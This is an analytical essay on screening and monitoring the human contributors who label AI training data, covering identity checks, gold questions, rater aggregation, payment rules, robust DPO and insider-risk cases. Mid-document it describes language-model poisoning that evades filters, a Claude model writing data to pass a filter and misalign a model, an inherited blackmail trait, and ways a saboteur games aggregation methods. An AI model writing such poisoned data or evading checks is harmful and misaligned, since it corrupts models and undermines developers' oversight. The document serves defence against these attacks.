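Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an adversary, the check costs $50 per person, and a wrongful rejection costs the applicant and the vendor a combined $2,000. With the error rates above, the check pays for itself only if an adversary would do more than about $167,000 of harm. A contributor who compares ordinary chatbot answers might not be able to do that much harm, but someone who can see an unreleased model or write the grading rules for a large training run might.

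The share of adversaries matters just as much. If rivals or governments want a role enough that one applicant in 100 is an adversary, the threshold falls to about $17,000. Letting flagged applicants respond also lowers the threshold. Suppose the vendor spends $100 reviewing each flagged case, corrects nine in ten wrongful flags and clears no adversaries. With one adversary in 1,000 applicants, the threshold falls from $167,000 to about $72,000. A vendor that counts only its own costs will set these thresholds too low, because most of the cost of a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant.

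Storing identity records is another risk, since someone can steal them. Hackers breached Mercor in early 2026, and the stolen material apparently included videos of workers talking to its AI systems. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, contractors filed five lawsuits alleging that the breach could have exposed addresses and Social Security numbers. Stolen identity documents could also help other people pass identity checks. Collecting the records may itself be unlawful in some places. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law, alleging, among other things, that Outlier's biometric checks are invasive (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

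These costs favour light checks for most contributors and deeper ones for a few. A vendor could verify the identity and skills of everyone it hires, and ask for a declaration of interests before each project. It could reserve in-person meetings and calls to former employers for people who review others' work, handle unreleased models or test for dangerous abilities. Meeting 50 such people is practical, but meeting all 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025 would not be. Contributors often move between these groups, so the vendor would need to check people again when they gain more access. Otherwise, someone could pass the light check for a job rating chatbot answers and later write grading rules without a deeper check.

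## Checking the work: test questions, overlapping raters and payment rules

A rented account can pass every check on its owner, so a vendor also needs ways to catch bad work without knowing who did it. Even a contributor whose identity is genuine may stop trying once she has the job. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, credit David Evans of the online course company Udacity with raising this problem in peer grading, where a student may do her best on the test that qualifies her to grade other students' homework, then take less care over the real assignments.

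### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose right answer the developer already knows, mixed in with ordinary work to test the contributor. If 5% of a contributor's tasks are gold questions and she corrupts 40 tasks at random, the chance that she corrupts at least one gold question is:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

She is harder to catch than you would expect from that figure, because honest people get gold questions wrong too. Suppose each contributor does 1,000 tasks, 50 of them gold questions, and honest mistakes affect 5% of answers. An honest contributor will fail two or three gold questions, and the saboteur four or five. If the vendor investigates everyone who fails at least five, it will investigate about 45% of such saboteurs and 10% of honest contributors. Gold questions work much better against an opportunist who guesses on everything, since someone guessing between two answers would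 fail about 25 of the 50.

Gold questions can't catch a saboteur who avoids the subjects they cover. If none of them mentions a particular company, a contributor can corrupt every comparison about that company and still get a perfect score. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, add that gold questions don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph, and may fail when people collude. Contributors who share a chat channel could easily pass around answers to gold questions that the vendor reuses.

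Preference labels are hard to test because people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues conclude that a good one should look like an ordinary task and have an answer that careful people are almost certain to choose. The contributor in their model who pays attention 60% of the time chooses answer A only eight percentage points less often than careful people when 70% of them prefer it, but 19 points less often when 98% do. For the gap to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, the vendor would need about 150 comparisons with 70% agreement but only about 18 with 98% agreement.

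Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help pick such questions and tried them on paid annotators recruited through Prolific. The questions revealed the annotators' behaviour better than a traditional survey check, which tells people to choose a particular option. But a question that nearly everyone answers correctly tests attention much more than judgement. Wen and colleagues' models misled careful raters with convincing arguments, and those raters would probably have answered such a question correctly.

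A vendor can also test attention without knowing any right answers, by showing a contributor the same comparison twice. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, compares this self-consistency check with the usual practice of having an expert review a sample of the labels. The expert's own taste makes the review less informative. On a comparison that splits careful people 70 to 30, a careful contributor agrees with a careful expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and one who pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise guesses agrees 55% of the time. That gap is too small to be much use. With the repeated comparison, if people have firm preferences, the careful contributor always repeats her choice, while the less attentive one repeats hers 68% of the time (0.6² + 0.64 × 0.5).

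The self-consistency check misses anyone who is consistently wrong. A contributor who is paid to favour one company, or who always picks the longer answer to save effort, will make the same choice both times.

### Several raters for each item

A vendor can give each item to several people and accept the majority's answer. Suppose it assigns three raters at random from a large pool in which a share f are adversaries working together. They control the majority with probability:

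3f² × (1 − f) + f³

| Adversaries' share of the pool | One rater per item | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Overlap is very effective when adversaries are rare but makes things worse when they are the majority. It also protects clear questions much better than contested ones, because a lone adversary casts the deciding vote when the other two raters disagree. The table leaves out these votes, so it understates adversaries' influence even when they make up only 5% of raters. If honest people split 70 to 30 on a comparison, two of them disagree 42% of the time, and at that 5% rate a lone adversary decides a further 5.7% of such comparisons.

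The calculation holds only if raters are assigned at random and each account belongs to a different person. Someone with 40 rented accounts in a pool of 200 controls 20% of the votes and may sometimes supply all three ratings for an item. Overlap within one vendor doesn't protect against dishonesty by the vendor, so a developer worried about that would have to send some of the same items to another vendor. Overlap also doesn't correct errors that honest raters share.

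### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how each rater tends to err when nobody knows the right answers. They had doctors' assessments of patients in mind, but it works in the same way for people who label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

1. Take the majority's label for each item as a provisional answer.
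2. For each rater, count how often they call an item unsafe when the provisional answer is unsafe, and how often when it is safe. Count how common each kind of item is, too.
3. For each item, work out how likely its raters would have been to give the labels they gave if it were unsafe, and if it were safe. Combine these figures with how common each kind is to get a probability that the item is unsafe.
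4. Replace the provisional answers with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, and that half of all items are unsafe. Ana calls an answer unsafe, and the other two call it safe. The majority says safe, but the estimates point the other way:

- If the answer is unsafe, the chance of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
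- If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

The method can even use labels from a saboteur who is wrong too consistently. If most raters are honest and one person gives the wrong label 90% of the time, the estimates will reveal that error rate, and that person's "safe" becomes good evidence that an item is unsafe.

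A patient saboteur can exploit the same feature. Suppose she labels honestly on almost every subject, so the method estimates that she is right 95% of the time. She then lies about one company, and two honest raters, each right 80% of the time, contradict her. The method gives her answer a weight of 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038 and theirs 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. It therefore assigns her lie a 54% probability of being correct and accepts it, although a simple majority vote would reject it. Estimating errors separately for each subject would help, but the vendor would need many more labels from each person and would have to guess which subjects matter.

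Dawid and Skene also assumed that raters make their mistakes independently. Colluders break that assumption, and if there are enough of them, the method may treat their answers as correct and mark the honest raters as inaccurate. It may also mark people who sincerely disagree with the majority as inaccurate, because it allows only one right answer per item.

### When most of the raters may be dishonest

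Steinhardt and colleagues showed that a developer can get good results even when most raters are adversaries who collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. In their setting, people rate the quality of items on a scale from 0 to 1, much as reviewers at a vendor grade written demonstrations, and the developer wants to keep the best ones. The proof relies on three conditions:

- At least a share α of the raters are reliable. The developer doesn't need to know which ones, and α can be below half.
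- Reliable raters make independent errors and put the items in roughly the order the developer would. They can be harsher or more lenient than the developer.
- The developer rates a small random sample of the items itself, after everyone else has finished.

Reliable raters broadly agree, so they form one large group. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer compares each group's ratings with its own and keeps the best match. Two raters seldom see the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern across all the ratings. It also lets each rater pick only a fixed number of top items. Otherwise a spammer who gave half the items full marks would have more influence than an honest rater who thought only a tenth deserved them.

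The developer needs its own ratings when α, the share of honest raters, is below half. Adversaries could copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to the wrong items, and the developer couldn't tell from the raters' answers alone which group was honest.

Let β be the share of items the developer wants to keep and ε the loss of average quality it will accept. With at least 99% probability, the method finds a set whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, provided that each person's workload is at least some constant times these amounts:

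ratings by each contributor: 1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the developer: log(1 ÷ (α × β × ε)) ÷ (β × ε²)

Neither amount grows with the size of the dataset if the number of raters grows with it, but both can be very large. If 80% of raters are reliable, and the developer keeps half the items and accepts a loss of 0.1, the first formula gives about 39,000 ratings per contributor, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. At 20 ratings an hour, that is about a year of full-time work. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for contributors is probably higher than necessary.

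The theorem also offers almost no protection against poisoning by a few well-chosen items, though it does protect against bulk spam. At a loss of 0.1, a tenth of the chosen items could be worthless, and reversing just half a percent of the labels did serious harm in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.005 would multiply each contributor's work by 20⁴, or 160,000.

### Paying people to agree

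Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward contributors according to how their answers compare with other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Simply paying people to agree invites them to give the same answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach anyway, which the vendor estimates from their answers to unrelated items:

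score = agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items

Suppose that people judge whether each answer is good or bad, and that about half are good.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each answer honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

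Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their payment rule, working hard and answering truthfully is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by being the only one to change. This equilibrium also pays everyone the most. Under some earlier rules, always saying "good" could pay more than telling the truth. If each task has even a small chance of including a trusted rater who answers truthfully and is right more than half the time, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium. They argue that using enough questions with known answers to create the same incentive would waste a great deal of effort.

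The last row of the table shows a weakness that matters more now than in 2013. The proof assumes that people who make no effort can only guess, but a chatbot can give them answers that vary from item to item. Two people who copy its answers look like very good raters and earn more than honest ones, and the same would happen if both always chose the longer of two answers. If only one of them cheats, the other's honest answers will usually expose the difference, but if both are already cheating in the same way, the rule gives neither a reason to stop.

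Another assumption is that each task has a right answer. A contributor with unusual but sincere tastes will agree with fewer people and earn less, so she has a reason to report what she expects others to prefer.

The rule fails when someone else pays raters for favourable answers. Suppose the vendor pays a bonus of $1 per point, and honest raters earn an average of 30 cents per item. A rater who reverses her honest answer agrees with an honest partner 20% of the time instead of 80%, so her expected score falls from 0.3 to −0.3 and she loses 60 cents on average. If a company offers her $5 for each answer in its favour, reversing an unfavourable answer gains her a net $4.40.

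In this example, the vendor could make lying unprofitable by raising the bonus above $8.33 per point. But it doesn't know which items the company cares about, so it would have to pay the higher rate on all of them. For 100,000 items, the bonuses would cost about $250,000 instead of $30,000, while the company would spend $2,500 to buy 500 answers. A contributor acting from conviction might lie without being paid and accept the 60-cent loss.

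### Bonuses for careful preference labels

Recent work has focused on the more ordinary problem of contributors who save effort. In both papers, Liu and colleagues study how a developer should base pay on the results of its checks. One option is a fixed bonus for everyone who passes a test. The other is a linear contract, which raises pay steadily with the measured quality of the work.

Earlier theory favoured the fixed bonus. If contributors can only either work or shirk, a long enough test separates the two almost perfectly, and the developer's loss from not being able to observe their effort shrinks exponentially. But people can also work slightly less hard. Liu and colleagues showed that when effort can take any value, this loss shrinks much more slowly. With n checked answers, it is roughly proportional to:

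fixed bonus: 1 ÷ √(n × log n)

linear contract: 1 ÷ n

Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the loss by about 56% under a fixed bonus and 75% under a linear contract. No other kind of contract reduces the loss faster than the linear one as checks are added. Under the linear contract, a question that carries twice as much information about a contributor's attention has the same effect as two ordinary questions.

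These results assume that contributors want money and dislike effort, and that nobody else is paying them. Hao and Duan's model of deliberate misreporting comes closer to describing an adversary. In their model, the developer deals with the same people repeatedly and tries to learn who is most accurate. This approach might not catch someone who stays accurate until she gets a question she cares about.

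### Training that tolerates bad labels

Some bad labels will get past any check, so researchers have tried to limit the harm those labels do in training. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise. Common remedies include label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right, and dropping the noisiest pairs. Most of these methods are designed for random mistakes, not deliberate ones.

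Yang and colleagues designed two versions of DPO to withstand deliberately reversed labels. In the simplified form of DPO they had used to study attacks, reversing a label shifts training by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers differ more. The developer can calculate this amount without knowing whether the label is honest, so an attacker can't hide a pair's influence by reversing its label. One version deletes the K pairs whose reversal would shift training most, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer thinks likely. The other keeps every pair but gives the most influential ones less weight.

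They proved a limit on how far each step of training can stray from what clean data would have produced. For the version that deletes pairs, its simplest form is:

(K × c + S) ÷ N + K × c ÷ (N − K)

N is the number of pairs, S is the total push of the deleted pairs, and c is the largest push among the pairs that remain. The first term covers the harm from deleting good data, and the second covers reversed labels that survive. Without any deletion, K reversed labels can shift a step by at most S ÷ N, which is never larger than this limit, so the formula alone doesn't prove that deleting pairs is better than doing nothing. Deletion helps when the deleted pairs resemble the rest, because removing them then changes little.

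In experiments on three preference datasets, deletion helped most when the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs. An attacker who knew about the defence could reverse pairs just below the cut-off. The developer also has to guess K, and will leave more of the attack in place if the guess is too low or delete good data if it is too high. The theory covers only the simplified model, though there are some preliminary tests on small, more realistic models.

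Shi and colleagues also used the safety ranking from their poisoning experiment to clean data. They removed a small number of the lowest-ranked pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest did better on safety. They were removing existing errors rather than a planted attack, but the method should also have some value against an attack. Reversing a label swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so if an attacker reversed the labels on the pairs that teach the most about safety, those pairs would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

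A developer could also use such a ranking to decide which pairs need more raters. Having two more people label all 102,000 pairs in that dataset would take 10,200 hours at 20 pairs an hour, or about $153,000 at the American survey's median wage. Getting four more labels for each of the 510 most suspicious pairs would cost about $1,530. But a ranking based on safety features would miss an attack that targets something other than safety.

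### What content filters miss

Developers often screen training examples for harmful or suspicious content. This works well when the poisoned examples look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tested their filters on older attacks, and a language model judge caught every poisoned example. They then tried a dataset of short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference for a particular person, country or religion, from which they had removed every answer that visibly referred to the preferred subject.

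The judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of these examples, depending on the subject, even when the researchers told it how the attack worked and what the answers secretly favoured. After training on the filtered pro-Catholic data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers to questions about its preferences. The figure was 64% when the researchers instead deleted a random tenth of the data, and close to zero for models trained on comparable clean data. Having another model reword every answer reduced the figure only to 44%. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped the attack.

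An ordinary contributor would struggle to do this alone, so a vendor that supplies an entire dataset is the more plausible attacker. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Mixing the work of many contributors may therefore dilute a hidden preference like this one but not a backdoor like theirs. The poisoned examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

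Filters can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal report from Google DeepMind, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini model picked up from demonstrations written by another model. The traits included confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which examples pass the traits on. Their results suggest that when contributors paste in a chatbot's answers, the developer's model might also acquire some of that chatbot's habits, even if every answer is correct.

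*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a filter similar to those it uses on its own training data. A Claude model tried to write data that would pass the filter and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and filtering is only one of its defences.

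The contest favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the filter and didn't have to imitate real training data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026). A contributor would normally have neither advantage, and a reviewer might well question a large batch of stories that nobody had ordered. Anthropic next plans a more realistic experiment, in which the agent's examples make up only a small part of the training data. Until someone runs such a test, the result is better evidence that harmless-looking data can do harm than that a contributor could get such data into a commercial model.

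Checking the trained model can catch some of what filters miss. Draganov and colleagues asked a model with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan direct questions about what it liked. A second model judged that something was wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

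## Watching for insider risk while people work

Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, on purpose or not. It can rise after hiring as a person's finances, health or feelings about the employer change. A contributor can do excellent work and still copy the prompts for a competitor, though she may have had no such plan when she started.

Outsiders can also approach people who already have the job. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while he had secret ties to Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026, according to NDTV's reprint of a Reuters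 investigation, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

Criminals advertise for insiders. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study by the security company Intel 471 of 85 records of the trade in insiders, mostly from criminal forums and messaging services. Of these, 45 involved recruitment. Recruiters offered payment per action, a share of the proceeds or a fee for introducing a colleague, and some proposed holding the money in escrow until the insider delivered. Technology was the second most targeted industry, after transport. The sample doesn't show how many employees accept such offers, and it isn't specific to AI data work.

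### The critical path

The best-known account of how an employee turns against an organisation comes from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015. They describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a disorder that affects judgement, or ties to people with hostile interests.
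2. Stress, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behaviour at work, such as security violations, unreported foreign travel or arguments with colleagues.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which ignores the behaviour or handles it so badly that it makes matters worse.

Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had long-standing contacts among hackers, had been bullied and had lost jobs. The army reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility. After she had a violent episode and was demoted, the army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified systems.

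The fourth element is the one an employer controls. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said security staff had humiliated him when he left. An offender has an obvious reason to blame someone else, but Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage in a study of critical infrastructure systems. They stress that most people with the predispositions never commit such acts, and that good management can take someone off the path.

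### How good are the warning signs?

In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite in support of the model, 92% of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, before giving protected information to a foreign government. Another supporting study found that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol.

But these percentages describe only people who were spies, and a security team also needs to know how common the same events are among everyone else. Suppose 80% of ordinary employees had a bad event at work over the same period. Learning that someone had one would then multiply the odds that they are a spy by only 1.15 (92 ÷ 80). The studies also cover only insiders who got caught, and they may have behaved more conspicuously than those who didn't.

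Hindsight makes some signs look more telling than they were. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba, reportedly walked out of an urgent meeting during a crisis and alienated colleagues in her field. Shaw and Sellers list both among her concerning behaviours, but most large offices have someone who behaves like that.

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), draws on a much larger collection of more than 3,000 incidents, which their institute at Carnegie Mellon University has gathered since 2001. All of them ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. The most common stressors were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245). The most common concerning behaviour was going to work for a competitor (89), and disgruntlement appears in only 57 incidents. Court records may leave out people's moods, but the low number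 is a reason not to treat unhappiness as a reliable sign of insider risk.

A developer would also do harm by screening for some of the predispositions. Shaw and Sellers count emigration from, or family visits to, a place associated with an adversary as a potential indicator, which would put a large share of AI researchers under suspicion. Other predispositions involve health information, which is sensitive and legally protected in many countries.

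Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will cause harm is not well established. They offer the model mainly as a way to assess people who have already come to an investigator's attention, which is a reasonable use. The signs closest to the harmful act, such as testing access to files that someone's job doesn't require, deserve the most weight. Even these are often absent. In a study of attacks on financial companies, the insider's planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases.

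### Do the indicators fit remote contractors?

Contractors count as insiders under the usual definitions. Gardner and colleagues include anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets, and *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* covers contractors, business partners and outsourcing firms. But the evidence on insiders comes largely from people with an employer, a supervisor and colleagues.

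Suppose a radiologist rates medical answers from home for six weeks. The vendor has never met her and wouldn't know that she is getting divorced or drinking more. In 31% of the attacks on financial companies, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans. The radiologist knows her coworkers only through a chat channel, and her contract may end before any pattern could appear.

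Dismissal, the most common stressor in the Carnegie Mellon collection, is routine in data work. When Mercor ended its Instagram project for Meta, about 5,000 people lost their assignment at once, and a vendor that treated dismissal as a warning sign would have had to suspect all of them.

The model fits better where data workers are long-serving employees in an office. Arends interviewed a Kenyan woman, given the pseudonym Grace, who had worked for Sama for more than a decade. Her supervisors could have noticed a change in her behaviour and addressed its cause.

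A vendor that uses short-term contractors has little choice but to watch for specific events. It can ask contractors about new jobs or clients before each project, check for changes to their payment accounts, and investigate anyone who downloads far more than the task needs. It should also close their work accounts when a project ends, which removes much of the opportunity for revenge.

### What vendors record

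Mercor makes its contractors install software that, according to a spokeswoman Tangermann cites, tracks their time to make sure they aren't cutting corners. Such products commonly log which programs are open, and some take periodic screenshots.

Sama's office in Nairobi had more layers of monitoring. Grace told Arends that she arrived at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan and logged into attendance software called Zoho. Meta's system then tracked her until 6 a.m., recording everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Kings Korodi, who co-founded a Nairobi group that organises tech workers, says productivity and accuracy scores also affect workers' income and whether they keep their jobs.

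| What the vendor records | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Absence; with biometrics, a substitute worker | Anything done by someone who turns up |
| Time on each task | Rushed work; hours claimed but not worked | A saboteur who works at a normal pace |
| Screen activity | A chatbot in another window; bulk copying | A phone pointed at the screen; the reason for a label |
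| Messages on the vendor's channels | Contributors sharing answers to gold questions | Anything said on a private phone |

Most of this monitoring shows whether people are working but gives little evidence of whose interests they serve. It is suited to catching opportunists, whose shortcuts leave traces. A deliberate adversary who reverses five labels a day would have a perfect attendance record and unremarkable screenshots.

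Thieves can also avoid the monitoring software. In Gardner and colleagues' data, the five most common ways of taking information appear 414 times in total. Email is the most common, with 141, but paper accounts for 80 and speech for 42. Monitoring a computer could easily miss those two methods, which make up nearly 30% of the total.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts how the records can be reused. An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose, limit it to what that purpose requires, and not use it for anything incompatible. Gardner and colleagues warn that a security team may break this rule by using data from outside the IT department. A vendor that collects working hours to calculate pay can't assume that it may also use them to score people's loyalty.

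### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the accusation. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

The criminal complaint, as described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, alleges the following. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to use, about six times that month. The company then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

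Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI during September. Many involved "what may be trade secrets", according to a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). According to the same filing, he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for that government, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to it.

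The charge is much narrower than some of the public statements. The FBI's director said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But the indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan only of intercepting oral communications, not of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

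On 24 November, a judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Possessing such material is different from stealing it, and prosecutors may still add charges.

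OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, which a hidden microphone would collect.

If the prosecutors are right about the September recordings, someone recorded meetings for weeks before OpenAI noticed. The footage and search records became useful once the company found the device and had a reason to look at them. Before that, an engineer looking up meeting rooms would have seemed ordinary.

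DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The bugging accusation supports this only in part, since Alfozan allegedly had no permission to use the room. Stronger support comes from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories.

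### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and asks for four measures against insider threats:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to an unreleased model's parameters or to the systems that control that access
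- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments for running models, because the Code treats a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage as an insider threat too
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The Code therefore covers contractors according to their access. An outside engineer who maintains the servers that store a model would need a background check. A rater who compares two answers in a web browser can't read or change the model's parameters, so the Code doesn't require one for her. Only the fourth measure applies to her work, and it lets the developer decide how to look for tampering. None of the four measures requires a developer to track how contributors spend their time.

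### Does surveillance create the grievances it looks for?

Critics of workplace monitoring can cite Shaw and Sellers' model in support of their case. Low pay, sudden dismissal and constant tracking are all sources of stress, and a company that responds to unhappy workers with more tracking may be adding the fourth element on the model's path, a problematic organizational response.

Monitoring raises a contributor's chance of being caught, but resentment of it can also raise her gain from doing harm. Suppose monitoring doubles her chance of being caught from 5% to 10%, and being caught would cost her $2,000. Her expected loss rises from $100 to $200. If resentment makes getting even worth more than $100 to her, the monitoring has made sabotage more attractive.

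Evidence on whether monitoring staff reduces misconduct is mixed, and none of it comes from AI data work. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because the existing staff changed their behaviour. But a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), covering 70 samples of workers, found that monitored workers performed no better, were slightly more stressed and misbehaved slightly more. The correlation with misbehaviour was only about 0.09, and some employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already misbehaving.

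Gardner and colleagues' guide also recommends positive incentives, and reports that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel the organisation supports them. This is another correlation, and well-run companies may differ from others in many ways besides how supported their employees feel.

These results are compatible if the type of monitoring matters. The restaurant software looked for theft, whereas a system that counts bathroom breaks intrudes on everyone and has no obvious connection to data poisoning or leaks. A vendor would probably do better to record only what people do with sensitive prompts and files, and to tell them what it records.

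Workers also have to trust the support they are offered. When Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in April 2026, it offered them counselling, but Grace told Arends that the counsellors had lunch with senior management. An employee with a grievance is unlikely to confide in someone she thinks will report it.

### Sabotage, leaking and whistleblowing

Suppose a data worker labels video from smart glasses and sees intimate scenes that the people filmed probably didn't know anyone would watch. If she mislabels the clips to damage the model, that is sabotage. If she sells them to a rival, she is leaking for gain. If she tells a privacy regulator, she is a whistleblower, and if she tells a journalist, she may be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense but without the legal protection. The last three cases could look identical to a system that checks for unusual file access.

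In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's AI glasses captured intimate recordings and that the company disclosed little about how it stored and used them. Sama's workers in Nairobi helped train the glasses' AI. According to Grace, Meta emptied their task queues around midnight on the day the story came out, and a search for possible sources followed. She recalled the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

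In April, Sama announced the layoffs after Meta ended its contract. Grace says workers heard that the exposé was the reason. Hers is the only account, given under a changed name, and neither company responded to Arends's request for comment. Her account doesn't establish that the companies identified or punished a source. But a threat like this could easily discourage other workers from reporting problems, such as a colleague tampering with data.

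The law protects some of these people much better than others:

- **European Union.** The Whistleblower Directive covers employees, the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It applies to breaches of data protection law and, since August 2026, of the AI Act. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.
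- **United States.** California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. A federal law gives anyone immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. That immunity doesn't extend to journalists.
- **Kenya.** Under the Employment Act, filing a well-founded complaint against an employer is not a fair reason for dismissal. Speaking anonymously to a foreign newspaper is harder to fit under that rule.

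Signatories of the EU Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, but a Kenyan employee of an American outsourcing firm would have trouble enforcing any European promise against her employer.

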